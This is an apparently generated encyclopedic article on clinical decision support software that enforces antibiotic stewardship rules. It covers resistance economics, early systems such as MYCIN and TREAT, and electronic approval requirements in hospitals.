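# Clinical decision support software that enforces antimicrobial stewardship rules

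## Antibiotic resistance as a shared cost, and where software enters the prescription

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information, advice or limits while they decide what to do for a patient. Hospitals and clinics use some of this software to apply the rules of antimicrobial stewardship, the organised effort to treat patients well with antibiotics while slowing the spread of bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. Most stewardship software runs inside the order entry system, the program clinicians use to order drugs and tests, so it can act on a prescription both before and after the first dose.

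Stewardship rules exist because antibiotics become less effective the more they are used. Van Schooneveld (2011) observed in *Antimicrobial stewardship* that antimicrobials, the group that includes antibiotics, are the only drugs for which this is true. A blood pressure pill, for example, works as well for the next patient however many people took it before.

### How treatment breeds resistance

A person carries more bacteria than human cells, and most of them do no harm. An antibiotic taken for a bladder infection also reaches many of these harmless bacteria. It kills the susceptible ones, while any that have a defence against it, through a chance mutation or a gene from another species, survive and multiply in their place. The patient notices nothing, but may carry the resistant strain for years and pass it to family or to other patients on a ward.

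According to Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, the vast majority of the resistance that medical use of antibiotics produces arises in bystander bacteria, which the treatment was not meant to kill. A longer course exposes these bacteria for longer, and a broad-spectrum antibiotic, one active against many kinds of bacteria including some resistant ones, exposes more of them. This weakens the case for bigger doses and longer courses, which had seemed to follow from the 1945 warning by Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, that too-small doses would educate microbes to resist. Stewardship rules therefore push mostly towards shorter courses and narrower drugs.

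Resistance does not reliably fade when doctors stop using a drug. In a German review, *Voraussetzungen für einen rationalen Antibiotikaeinsatz auf der Basis von Antibiotic Stewardship (ABS)*, de With, Draenert and colleagues (2026) describe co-selection, in which using one drug selects for resistance to another that is chemically unrelated. Resistance to a drug may even grow after doctors stop prescribing it, if they keep prescribing the other.

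Resistance caused more than a million deaths worldwide in 2021 and contributed to 4.7 million, according to World Health Organization figures reported in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026); it could cause about 39 million between now and 2050. These totals rely on modelling and may be too low in some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* reports that a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries found that resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested.

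The 2026 *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats Report* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that these threats cause 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths in the United States each year. Drug-resistant germs account for more than 9.3 million of the infections and more than 39,000 of the deaths, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026). *Clostridioides difficile* causes the rest. This gut bacterium is not typically resistant, but it flourishes when antibiotics kill its competitors. The 2019 edition estimated 2.8 million infections and 35,000 deaths. CIDRAP's *CDC report shows rise in drug-resistant infections, deaths in US* reports both sets of figures, along with the agency's warning that its methods have changed too much for a direct comparison.

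### Who pays and who decides

Foster and Grundmann (2006), in *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, compared antibiotic use with the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the benefit but bears only a small share of the damage to the grass, so everyone keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. Similarly, a patient who takes an antibiotic gets the cure, while the loss of effectiveness is spread across everyone who may need the drug later.

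A small model makes the conflict exact. Let u be the amount of antibiotic use, I(u) the health that patients gain from treatment, and E(u) the share of the drugs' power that survives that much use. The health of society is the product:

S(u) = I(u) × E(u)

I peaks at the level of use that is best for individual patients, so a slight cut from that level barely harms them. If E is still falling at that point, the same cut preserves some of the drugs' effectiveness and raises S, so the best level for society is lower than the best level for patients. How much lower depends on the shape of E, which Foster and Grundmann said was unknown. If moderate use barely reduces E, the two levels nearly coincide, and it is enough to stop prescriptions that do no good. If E drops steeply, society would gain from leaving some mild infections untreated or keeping certain drugs for life-threatening cases, and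 someone would have to refuse the other patients.

Specialists disagree about whether antibiotic use is a tragedy of the commons. *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons* (O'Brien, Blumberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of about 1,500 people in which nearly half of the infectious disease experts believed that antibiotic use typically ends in such a tragedy, although mathematical models had only rarely produced one. Jamrozik and Heriot argue that resistant bacteria pass imperfectly from person to person, so resistant infections occur mainly in people who have taken antibiotics themselves. Part of the harm therefore falls on the patient who took the drug, in a later infection. This weakens the comparison with selfish herders on a commons, but it matters less for the doctor on the ward, because the patient's later infection is nearly as remote from the prescribing decision as a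 stranger's would be.

A doctor prescribing antibiotics acts for both the patient and the community, and professional custom puts the patient first. The patient is present, while the harm from one more prescription is tiny and comes later, and nobody will trace next year's failed treatment back to it. Jamrozik and Heriot add that prescribers also act in their own interest, because they fear censure for treating too little, whatever happens to the patient. A doctor unsure of the diagnosis tends to prescribe a broader drug, although the same uncertainty makes the drug less likely to help.

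### Harms to the patient who takes the drug

Apart from contributing to resistance, antibiotics can also harm the person taking them. They can cause allergic reactions and organ damage, and they raise the risk of *C. difficile* infection, which can cause severe diarrhoea and sometimes death. A doctor who considered only the patient would still have to weigh these harms.

Withholding antibiotics for a cold serves both the patient and the public. Viruses cause colds, so antibiotics cannot help the patient and may do harm, and their use breeds resistance. According to Jamrozik and Heriot, almost a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals offer the patient no benefit, so no one would have to sacrifice anything under a rule against those prescriptions.

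The interests of a patient and of later patients can conflict. For example, a gravely ill patient may have a one in fifty chance of carrying a germ that resists the standard drug but not a much broader one. The broader drug is the better choice for this patient unless its side effects are markedly worse. But if fifty such patients receive it, on average forty-nine of them will not have needed it, and treating them still selects for resistance. A rule that withholds the broader drug here is a shared-good constraint: a limit on what a doctor may do for one person, set to protect something many people depend on. Whether the rule is a good one depends on how much weight later patients should get, which one early advice program tried to express in a formula.

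The CDC classes at least 28% of outpatient antibiotics as unnecessary, and about 30% of those in acute care hospitals as unnecessary or suboptimal (the wrong drug, dose or duration). It still uses both figures, though the first is based on visits from 2010 to 2015 and the second on a 2014 report. AONL's *Study finds stewardship needed to combat ED antibiotic overuse for older adults* describes 838,929 US emergency visits between 2013 and 2025 by people aged 65 or older with respiratory infections that never call for antibiotics. Overuse occurred in 38.5% of those visits.

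### One order, from suspicion to stop date

Hospitals respond with stewardship programs, usually run by infectious disease doctors and pharmacists. These programs have two main tools. Under an approval requirement, also called preauthorization or prior approval, a prescriber needs permission from another person or a program to use a restricted antibiotic. In audit and feedback, stewardship staff review orders after treatment has begun and advise the prescriber, who is usually free to decline the advice.

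Both tools need staff, who are in short supply. De With and colleagues cite a guideline that calls for at least one full-time post per 500 beds, but German hospitals mostly fail to release the staff. Stewards work office hours, see only some of the prescriptions, and may go easy on colleagues to avoid conflict. In *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, Bosetti, Grant and Catho (2025) argue for software because it can check every order at any hour. Software also removes the pressure to placate colleagues from individual checks, although the people who configure it still face that pressure.

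A 70-year-old woman might arrive at the emergency department with fever, shaking and pain over one kidney, leading the doctor to suspect a bacterial infection. Before anyone chooses a drug, the software can remind staff to send blood and urine for culture. The laboratory will try to grow the bacteria from these samples, but this may fail if she has already had an antibiotic. The software may also raise an alert for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt immediate treatment, so it can encourage antibiotic use as well as restrain it.

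A patient with a kidney infection cannot wait for laboratory results, so the doctor starts empiric treatment, which is treatment begun before tests identify the germ and the drugs that work on it. The choice of drug is an informed guess based on her symptoms, her history and the resistance common in the area. If the doctor picks meropenem, a very broad drug that many hospitals restrict, the software can *block* the order until a steward approves it, *ask* which infection the doctor is treating and why this drug is needed, or *suggest* a narrower drug such as ceftriaxone, perhaps beside an estimate of this patient's risk of a resistant germ. The software can also *preselect* a treatment, so that the standard order form for kidney infection opens with the drug, the dose and a seven-day course already filled in, and the doctor has to change them to order anything else.

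A hard stop blocks a prescription until the doctor meets its condition. A soft stop also interrupts, but the doctor can dismiss it. Proceeding against the software's advice is called an override. Bosetti and colleagues describe the choice between hard and soft stops as a balance of force and persuasion, since strict prompts can provoke opposition and optional ones are easy to ignore. Every prompt also takes some of the clinician's attention, and clinicians who see many alerts of little use become less attentive to the next one, which researchers call alert fatigue.

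By Tuesday evening bacteria are growing in her blood culture. A mass spectrometer, which recognises microbes by the weights of their proteins, can then identify the species within 15 to 30 minutes, de With and colleagues write, but finding out which drugs will work takes a further test. On Wednesday the results show an ordinary strain of *E. coli* that several narrow drugs will kill. The software can show the doctor this result with a proposal to switch. The laboratory can influence the choice less overtly by listing the narrow drugs that work and leaving the broad ones off its report. Changing to a narrower drug, or stopping, once more is known is called de-escalation.

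The prescription won't change automatically. The woman feels better, the team credits the drug she is on, and continuing it is easiest. A review is therefore planned for day two or three. Software can remind the team when the review is due, or add her to the list that the stewards work through for audit and feedback.

The last point where software can enter the prescription is the stop date. An order without one continues until someone remembers to end it. If a doctor orders seven days of treatment on Monday, the order can expire after Sunday's dose unless someone renews it. This suits a patient who needs seven days, but a forgotten renewal could be dangerous for someone with an infected heart valve, who needs weeks of treatment.

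Most of these actions are based on fixed rules that experts wrote from guidelines. Machine-learning models, which find patterns in past patients' records, were still mostly experimental in this field in 2025, according to Bosetti and colleagues.

### Counting antibiotic use

To tell whether stewardship changes prescribing, hospitals measure antibiotic use, usually in days of therapy. This measure adds one for each drug on each day that a patient receives it. A patient who receives two drugs a day from Monday to Wednesday has six days of therapy, though only three days have passed. One narrow-spectrum drug a day from Thursday to Sunday would bring the total to ten. Hospitals then divide their totals by the number of days patients spent in the hospital, so that they can compare their use with that of larger or smaller hospitals. In the United States, they do this through the CDC's national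 reporting system, which covered 4,362 acute care hospitals by January 2025.

Countries more often measure use in defined daily doses, calculated by dividing the total grams of a drug by the standard daily amount for an adult. If the standard is 2 grams and a patient gets 4 grams a day for three days, that is six defined daily doses but three days of therapy. The unit works with pharmacy sales data, which don't include who took what on which day. It is misleading for children because their doses are smaller.

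A survey can also count the patients on antibiotics at one moment. In 2023, 49.7% of 13,653 patients at 218 US hospitals were on antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *1 in 2 US hospital patients received an antibiotic in 2023*. Among the hospitals that had also taken part in 2015, the share barely changed, from 49.2% to 49.1%, while stewardship programs spread to nearly all hospitals. The researchers warned against reading this as failure, partly because a lower share of patients on antibiotics does not necessarily mean better use.

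Days of therapy has a similar limitation, because it counts every drug equally, however broad its spectrum. Replacing meropenem with a narrow penicillin leaves the count unchanged, and replacing one very broad drug with two narrow ones doubles it, even if the change does less harm to the patient's other bacteria. Researchers who want to know whether software has moved doctors towards narrower drugs therefore count days of broad-spectrum treatment separately.

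## Early advice programs and the first system to price future resistance, 1972 to 2010

The first programs to advise doctors on antibiotics were designed to recommend what a good specialist would choose for the individual patient. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on one of them, MYCIN, in 1972. A doctor typed answers to questions at a terminal, and the program listed the germs that were probably causing the infection and recommended drugs. By 1978 it held almost 500 if-then rules, which its developers had drawn from infectious disease specialists.

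### MYCIN's rules

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* (1976) explains that MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a treatment, the program had to establish whether any germ needed treating, which depended on whether the germ was causing disease. One rule held that a germ from a normally sterile part of the body was probably causing disease. No rule could work out where a sample had come from, so the program asked the doctor.

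Specialists are rarely sure of such rules, so each rule carried a certainty factor from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). If a bacterium was Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, one rule gave a certainty of 0.8 that it belonged to Enterobacteriaceae, the family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

Suppose the laboratory is certain of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure about growth in air (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of the three figures, 0.6, as its confidence that all the conditions held, and multiplied it by the rule's own 0.8 to get 0.48. If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, the program would have ignored the rule. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, that rule closed half of the remaining gap to certainty:

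0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

Once it had a list of likely germs, MYCIN looked up the drugs that worked on each. For *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, results from Stanford's laboratory gave gentamicin a 96% chance of working and carbenicillin 65%. The program treated drugs within five percentage points of each other as equal and did not require replacing a drug the patient was already taking if it might work. It then applied the specialists' rankings, checked for reasons to avoid a drug in this patient, and looked for one drug that could cover several suspected germs. These criteria accounted for existing resistance at Stanford but not for how MYCIN's recommendations might affect future resistance there.

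### A test against specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with human prescribers on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They gave the same case summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a trainee specialist, a junior doctor and a medical student, and included the treatment each patient had actually received as a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions in random order, without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

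The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist trailed MYCIN by two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN higher, but the results suggest that it performed at about a specialist's level on this task.

MYCIN failed to win over a majority of the evaluators in three cases. It had recommended penicillin alone each time, and most of the evaluators who objected wanted two drugs. Yet in all ten cases, its choices would have worked against the germ eventually identified. The treating doctors also never missed a treatable germ, but they had prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none. Yu and colleagues favoured a narrower choice because it limits harm to the patient from toxic effects and from superinfection,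 a new infection that takes hold during treatment.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Its developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they could have tested it on wards with little extra work, but expected doctors to reject it. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult the program, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take up to an hour.

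Funding was also hard to find, two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving, and the computer scientists wanted to work on newer designs. Active development stopped in late 1978. Within five years, a new generation of broad, relatively safe antibiotics had made much of the program's knowledge obsolete. Its method remained in use after that because the team had also released EMYCIN, a version without the medical rules. Wyatt credits EMYCIN with encouraging widespread experiments with "expert" systems in the early 1980s.

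### The program at LDS Hospital

Developers at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City connected their program to the hospital's computerised records so that data did not have to be retyped. The program used laboratory and X-ray results, allergies, common resistance patterns in the hospital, and data on how the body handles each drug. When a doctor ordered treatment, it could recommend a drug and adjust the dose for the patient's kidney and liver function. Doctors could still order something else.

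*A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents* (Evans, 1998) reports on a year of the program's use in a 12-bed intensive care unit. The study compared the 545 patients admitted that year with the 1,136 admitted over the previous two years. The table gives rates because the earlier period was twice as long, and comparing raw totals would exaggerate the improvement.

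| Per 100 patients admitted | Two years before | Year with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for drugs to which the patient had reported an allergy | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Excessive doses | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Mismatches between the drug and the germ's susceptibility | 18.1 | 2.2 |
| Adverse events from anti-infective drugs | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The study had no comparison unit, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. But the fall in mismatches was very large, and a computer with the right records can catch these errors by simple checking.

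The savings are less convincing. Among patients who received anti-infective drugs, those whose doctors always followed the program averaged $102 in drug costs and 10.0 days in hospital, compared with $340 and 12.9 days before the program was introduced. Patients whose doctors departed from its advice at least once averaged $427 and 16.7 days. Those doctors may have made worse decisions, but their patients may also have been sicker. Sicker patients stay longer, need more orders and give their doctors more occasions to disagree with the program.

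Combining the two groups removes this problem. Weighted by group size, the average stay is about 13.3 days and the average total hospital cost is about $35,400, both slightly higher than before the program. The average drug cost is about $261, still well below $340. The program therefore probably made treatment cheaper and safer without shortening hospital stays. Relias Media's commentary on the study, *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Anti-Infective*, reports that mortality stayed at 22% and notes that infection is usually only one of many problems in intensive care.

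The commentary also puts the override rate at about half. That figure is the share of treated patients (195 of 398) who had at least one treatment that differed from the program's advice, so doctors may have accepted far more than half of its individual recommendations. Relias Media's *Computer Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* describes the program as still running across the Intermountain Health Care system, and some of its developers went on to build a commercial product, TheraDoc.

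### TREAT and the charge for resistance

MYCIN and the LDS program could both favour a narrow-spectrum drug, but only when it was better, safer or cheaper for the patient or the hospital. Leonard Leibovici and Mical Paul in Israel developed TREAT with Steen Andreassen in Denmark and other colleagues. TREAT also factored in the harm that resistance could cause future patients.

TREAT estimated the chances of different infections with a causal probability network, a set of variables linked by arrows from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable. For example, an infection can put bacteria into the blood, and bacteria in the blood can cause shaking chills. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain kind of infection have bacteria in their blood, and that 60% of these patients have shaking chills, compared with 20% of the rest. Among 100 patients, 6 will have both bacteria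 and chills, and 18 will have chills without bacteria. A patient with chills therefore has a 6 in 24, or 25%, chance of bacteria in the blood. A network makes many such calculations together, so one new fact about the patient can change the estimated probabilities for the source of infection, the germ and the drugs likely to work. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, these numbers are probabilities, so they can be multiplied by the benefits and harms of treatment.

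Leibovici, Paul and Andreassen described how TREAT did this in *Balancing the benefits and costs of antibiotic drugs* (2010). The main benefit was a better chance of survival from early treatment with a drug that works. TREAT weighed this against the costs of buying and giving the drug, its side effects, and future resistance. It compared the balance for every treatment, including no antibiotic, which had no cost. They found that without a cost for resistance, such a model always recommends maximum treatment for moderate to severe infections, because even a small gain in survival outweighs the price and side effects of another drug.

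A charge of this kind must express later harm in the same unit as the present patient's health. It is the product of three quantities: the number of later treatment failures that one more course causes, the health lost in each failure, and the weight given to a future patient's health relative to the present patient's. Suppose that every hundred courses of a broad drug cause one later failure, in which a patient loses 800 days of healthy life. The charge is then 8 days per course if future patients count equally, and 4 days if they count half as much.

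Researchers can try to measure the failures and the health lost, although both are very uncertain. The weight cannot be measured, and the 2010 article describes choosing it as one of two moral decisions implicit in the model. The other is how to count the limited life expectancy and quality of life of patients who are old or very sick.

### When to choose the broad drug

The effect of the charge is easiest to see with two drugs, a narrow one and a broad one that also kills germs resistant to the narrow one. Let p be the chance that only the broad drug will work, and B the benefit to the patient of covering that case. The broad drug also does extra harm to the patient, c, such as side effects, and extra shared harm, s, through future resistance.

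If the narrow drug would have worked, the broad one brings no extra benefit. If it would not have worked, the broad drug brings B. Its expected benefit is therefore p × B, while its extra costs arise whichever germ the patient has. The doctor should choose the broad drug when

pB > c + s

or, dividing by B, when

p > (c + s)/B

Suppose that the broad drug gives a patient who needs it 100 days of healthy life (B), and that each use takes 2 days from the patient (c) and 8 from other people (s). A doctor who ignores the harm to other people should give the drug to anyone with more than a 2% chance of needing it. Including that harm raises the threshold to 10%, the figure that some hospital prompts later adopted. A patient with a 5% chance of needing the drug can expect to gain 5 days from it and lose 2, so withholding it takes 3 days from the patient on average and saves other people 8.

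The threshold also depends on how much the patient could lose:

| Benefit of covering the resistant germ (B) | Threshold without the shared cost | Threshold with the shared cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days (mild infection) | 10% | 50% |
| 100 days (serious infection) | 2% | 10% |
| 400 days (life-threatening infection) | 0.5% | 2.5% |

A charge for resistance is thus much less strict than a ban. Even with the charge, the patient with a 5% chance of carrying a resistant germ would get the broad drug in a life-threatening infection. A gravely ill patient with a 2% chance would not, because that is just under the threshold. The calculation is closest for gravely ill patients, for whom a mistake would be most serious, and a small error in p or s could reverse the decision.

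Every threshold implies a value for s, even if nobody chose that value. *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing* makes this point with data from a children's hospital in Cambodia. It suggests that doctors choose a threshold by clinical judgement and then work out the value of s it implies, because the cost of future resistance is so hard to estimate. At an example threshold of 21%, a model would have recommended a second-line drug for all 15 children whose infections were resistant to the standard one, and for 14 of the 33 who did not need it. With the invented figures for a serious infection, that threshold implies a shared cost of 19 days.

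A hospital may find it easier to discuss the same trade-off as a number of patients. *Using local clinical and microbiological data* calculates how many patients with sepsis must receive a carbapenem, such as meropenem, to spare one patient an ineffective first treatment. If each has a 10% chance of needing the drug, the number is ten. In economics, *Economic evaluation of antimicrobial resistance in curable sexually transmitted infections* tests a direct charge, adding a societal cost for each antibiotic consumed, alongside two other ways of accounting for resistance.

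### TREAT on the wards

In *Improving empirical antibiotic treatment using TREAT* (2006), Paul, Andreassen and colleagues first compared the system's recommendations with what doctors had prescribed unaided for 1,203 patients. In the cases they could judge, 70% of TREAT's choices worked against the germ the laboratory later found, compared with 57% of the doctors' choices, even though the doctors used more broad-spectrum drugs.

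The team then ran a cluster randomised trial with 2,326 patients at hospitals in Israel, Germany and Italy. They randomised wards rather than individual patients because a doctor who has used the program for one patient may treat the next one differently even without it. Empiric treatment was appropriate in 73% of cases on the TREAT wards and 64% on the other wards. After adjustment for hospital and ward, the odds of appropriate treatment were 1.48 times as high on the TREAT wards (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.11), so the true effect could be anything from trivial to large. The TREAT wards also had shorter hospital stays and lower antibiotic costs.

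Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013) recall in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* that the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics also fell. More patients got a drug that worked even though doctors used fewer of the broadest ones, which is possible when better estimates of p help doctors give those drugs to the patients who need them. Because the trial tested TREAT as a whole, it can't separate the effect of better prediction from that of the charge. It was also too small to show whether fewer patients died within a month. The cost of future resistance was lower on the TREAT wards, but this figure came from applying the program's own prices to the drugs used, not from measuring resistant bacteria.

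Appropriateness is an incomplete measure because researchers can judge it only when the laboratory finds a germ. *Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment, TREAT* reported a documented germ in only 162 of 511 patients on a Danish acute ward. Researchers could not tell whether a narrower drug would have been enough for the others.

TREAT entered routine use at Beilinson Hospital in Israel in 2015 and at Rambam Hospital in 2017. Leibovici, Paul and colleagues report in *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions* that, compared with the period before, appropriate treatment improved by 24% to 51%, the fatality rate fell by 12%, and prescribing shifted from broad-spectrum to narrow-spectrum antibiotics. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the trial because other things may have changed in the same years.

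Doctors nevertheless used TREAT less and less, until they had almost stopped and the system was withdrawn. Leibovici and colleagues still considered its results unmatched in stewardship, but wrote that it "failed with the users". They wanted a future version to help with doses, respond almost instantly, and be part of the patient's electronic file, so that doctors could enter data once and prescribe from the same screen. MYCIN's developers had identified double entry and slow responses as obstacles about forty years earlier, and the LDS program had largely solved the problem of double entry.

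### Should the present patient pay?

A doctor who follows TREAT's formula will sometimes give a patient a drug that is slightly worse for that patient in order to limit future resistance. Critics can object that this breaks the trust that medicine depends on, because the patient came for help and did not agree to run a risk for strangers. Defenders can reply that doctors already limit what they do for one patient for the sake of others, as when they ration intensive care beds or isolate someone with tuberculosis. But the isolated patient knows about the restriction and can contest it, while even the doctor may be unable to see the weight a program gives to future resistance. If it is legitimate to include that weight, doctors should at least be able to see when it has changed the recommendation.

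In its commentary on the LDS study, Relias Media warned against programs that serve a hospital's finances by steering doctors away from expensive but necessary drugs. The newest broad antibiotics are often expensive, so a hospital could use a single total for "cost" to meet a budget target while claiming to protect future patients. Showing the drug's price, its side effects and the cost assigned to future resistance separately would make this harder.

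Others may agree that a program should account for future resistance but object to the number it uses. Nobody knows precisely how many later failures one course of treatment causes, and a guess can look like a measurement once a program uses it in a calculation. The usual answer is that leaving out the penalty sets it at zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly too low. That justifies including some penalty, but not any particular value. Where the recommendation changes within the plausible range of s, a program could show the doctor this and leave the choice open.

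Resistance leaves most people unharmed and kills some, each of whom will be a known patient to another doctor. On this view, it is hard to defend giving future patients less weight merely because nobody can name them yet, though many people feel a stronger duty to the known patient than to unknown people who each face only a tiny risk. A discount for uncertainty is easier to defend, since a new drug may arrive before the old one fails, but it belongs in the estimate of later failures rather than in the moral weight.

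An argument from fairness rests on what people would choose before they knew whether they would be today's patient or a later one. In the example of the 5% chance, they would accept an expected loss of 3 days in one position to gain 8 in the other. The argument is weakest for a dying patient, who will not live to benefit from other people's restraint but may have benefited from it in the past. It also requires less sacrifice than it first seems to, because the share of later harm that falls on the patient who took the drug belongs in c rather than in s.

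Even someone persuaded by these arguments might not want the bedside doctor to weigh a patient's benefit against future resistance. Patients have reason to want a doctor who is wholly on their side, and doctors who each chose how much weight to give resistance would treat similar patients differently. A hospital could instead set the limit openly for everyone and let doctors argue for exceptions. The doctor would remain the patient's advocate, but someone else would need the authority to refuse.

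## Approval requirements move from the telephone into software, 1997 to 2026

In many hospitals, a doctor who wanted to prescribe a restricted antibiotic had to telephone an infectious disease specialist, describe the patient and get permission before the pharmacy would release the drug.

Some of the most persuasive early evidence for requiring approval came from an American county teaching hospital. White, Atmar and colleagues (1997) report in *Effects of requiring prior authorization for selected antimicrobials* that the hospital's spending on injectable antimicrobials fell by 32% after it began to require permission for some of them. Bacteria from its patients also became more susceptible to two large families of antibiotics, the beta-lactams (which include penicillins and cephalosporins) and the quinolones. The improvement was large in intensive care, smaller on other wards and slight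 among outpatients.

This pattern is useful because the study had no comparison hospital. A general change in the city's bacteria would probably have shown up among outpatients too, and the hospital had not changed its infection control. Patients with Gram-negative bacteria in their blood survived as often as before and waited no longer for an effective drug after the first positive blood culture. That waiting time leaves out the hours before the culture turns positive, when a doctor is still guessing and a delay may matter most.

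Telephone approval also took up specialists' time. Austin Health, a hospital in Melbourne, estimated that its infectious disease department would handle 3,640 approval calls a year. At two minutes each, the calls would take about three weeks of one person's working time and cause 8 to 14 interruptions a day.

### How an electronic approval works

Another Melbourne hospital, the Royal Melbourne, introduced a web-based system in March 2001, which Richards, Lim and colleagues describe in *Impact of a web‐based antimicrobial approval system on broad‐spectrum cephalosporin use*. The hospital wanted to reduce its use of ceftriaxone and cefotaxime, two similar broad-spectrum drugs. In 1999, only 26% of courses followed national guidelines. The hospital added both drugs to its restricted list and removed them from the shelves of its operating theatres and general wards.

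A doctor who wanted ceftriaxone for pneumonia now logged into a web form, entered the patient's record number, and chose the drug and the reason for it from menus. The only reasons listed were those in the national guidelines. For pneumonia, the doctor also had to confirm that the chest X-ray showed signs of it and that the patient met the criteria for severe disease. The software then immediately issued an approval number, which the doctor added to the prescription. The number consisted of the authoriser's initials, the date and the length of treatment allowed.

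If the reason was not on the menu, the doctor had to telephone the infectious disease registrar, a specialist in training. If the doctor could neither get approval through the form nor reach the registrar, the patient could have the drug for 24 hours.

*Impact of an electronic antibiotic advice and approval system on antibiotic prescribing* (Grayson, Melvani and colleagues, 2004) includes pharmacy enforcement among its conditions for success: pharmacists must not supply a restricted drug without an approval number, and wards must not keep their own stock. When an approval expires, the doctor has to make a second decision. Under one hospital's program, described in *Impact of an Antibiotic Stewardship Program*, doctors had to renew the authorisation every three days.

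At the Royal Melbourne, use of the two drugs fell from 38.3 defined daily doses per 1,000 bed days to 15.9 after one month, then rose to 21.2 after 15 months. The share of courses that matched the guidelines rose to 51%, and surgeons stopped using the drugs to prevent infection during operations. Writing the software cost about $6,000.

Yet approval numbers accounted for only 36% to 62% of the amount prescribed each month, and for 4% to 17% in the emergency department, where senior doctors had warned that a web form would take too long. Much of the drug therefore reached patients without approval, even as total use roughly halved. Removing the ward stock, teaching the staff and sending each unit reports on its prescribing probably contributed to the fall, but the study cannot separate their effects from that of the form.

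Austin Health, which already had strict telephone control, introduced its own software in 2002 to save specialists' time without letting antibiotic use rise. The software took over 48% of approvals for the most requested drugs, and use stayed roughly level. Grayson and colleagues had hoped for a higher share, but found that many of the remaining calls were requests for advice about difficult patients.

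Early on, the software mistakenly recommended 2 grams of ceftriaxone a day for pneumonia instead of the correct 1 gram, and use of the drug rose until staff noticed and corrected the error. Every doctor who consulted the software about pneumonia was given the wrong dose, whereas a specialist's mistake on the telephone would have misled only one caller.

The Royal Melbourne extended electronic approval to 28 drugs in January 2005. Buising, Thursky and colleagues (2008), in *Electronic antibiotic stewardship*, compared trends in antibiotic use over the five years before and the two years after. This is a stronger design than comparing averages because it allows for changes already under way. Growth in the use of several restricted drug groups slowed or reversed, most clearly for the newer cephalosporins, while use of extended-spectrum penicillins increased. Patients with Gram-negative bacteria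 in their blood did no worse.

By 2018, more than 60 Australian sites used one web-based approval system, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Information technology to support antimicrobial stewardship* (2018). Eight hospital networks in the state of Victoria installed an electronic approval system between 2009 and 2011, and their use of broad-spectrum antibiotics then fell by about 4.5% a year. In a 2014 survey, assessors judged 82.2% of prescriptions in these hospitals appropriate, compared with a national average of 74.4% in hospitals of a similar type. But nearly all of these hospitals also set up stewardship teams around the time they installed the software, so the software may explain only part of these results. The Commission also warns that doctors can obtain a drug by selecting a false reason.

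### Urgent doses that arrived late

Approval takes time even when the request is granted. *Impact of a Restrictive Antimicrobial Policy on the Process and Timing* (Winters, Thiemann and Brotman, 2010) measured the delay at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Doctors there needed approval for restricted drugs from 8 am to 10 pm but could order a first dose without it overnight, which created a natural comparison. The study examined 3,251 first doses that doctors ordered "stat" (immediately) over one year.

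| Share of urgent first doses given more than an hour after the order | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted drugs (approval needed by day only) | 46.1% | 38.8% |
| Unrestricted drugs | 36.4% | 36.6% |

Unrestricted drugs took about as long by day as by night, so a busier daytime hospital does not explain the day-night gap for restricted drugs. Approval seems to have delayed about 7 in every 100 urgent doses past the one-hour mark. Delays of more than two hours affected 24.0% of restricted doses by day and 16.4% at night.

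Winters and colleagues had no information on what happened to these patients, and suspected that some of the orders were not truly urgent. The hospital handled approvals by fax and telephone, outside the order entry system, so an electronic form with an instant answer might cause less delay. Still, more than a third of urgent doses were late even when they didn't need approval. The researchers suggested giving the first urgent dose without approval and requiring approval for later doses.

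### Treating first and deciding later

A Korean hospital with 859 beds adopted a rule of this kind in September 2016. The hospital had owned approval software since 2005 but had nobody to run it, so every request went through (Hwang and Kim, 2018, *Impact of an infectious diseases specialist-led antimicrobial stewardship programmes on antibiotic use*). It then hired an infectious disease specialist who spent about three hours a day on stewardship.

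To order a carbapenem, vancomycin or another drug reserved for highly resistant bacteria, a doctor filled in a form giving the reason. Treatment could begin immediately. The specialist read the patient's record, approved or rejected the order within 48 hours, and sent written advice either way. An approval usually lasted four to seven days, after which the specialist reviewed the case again.

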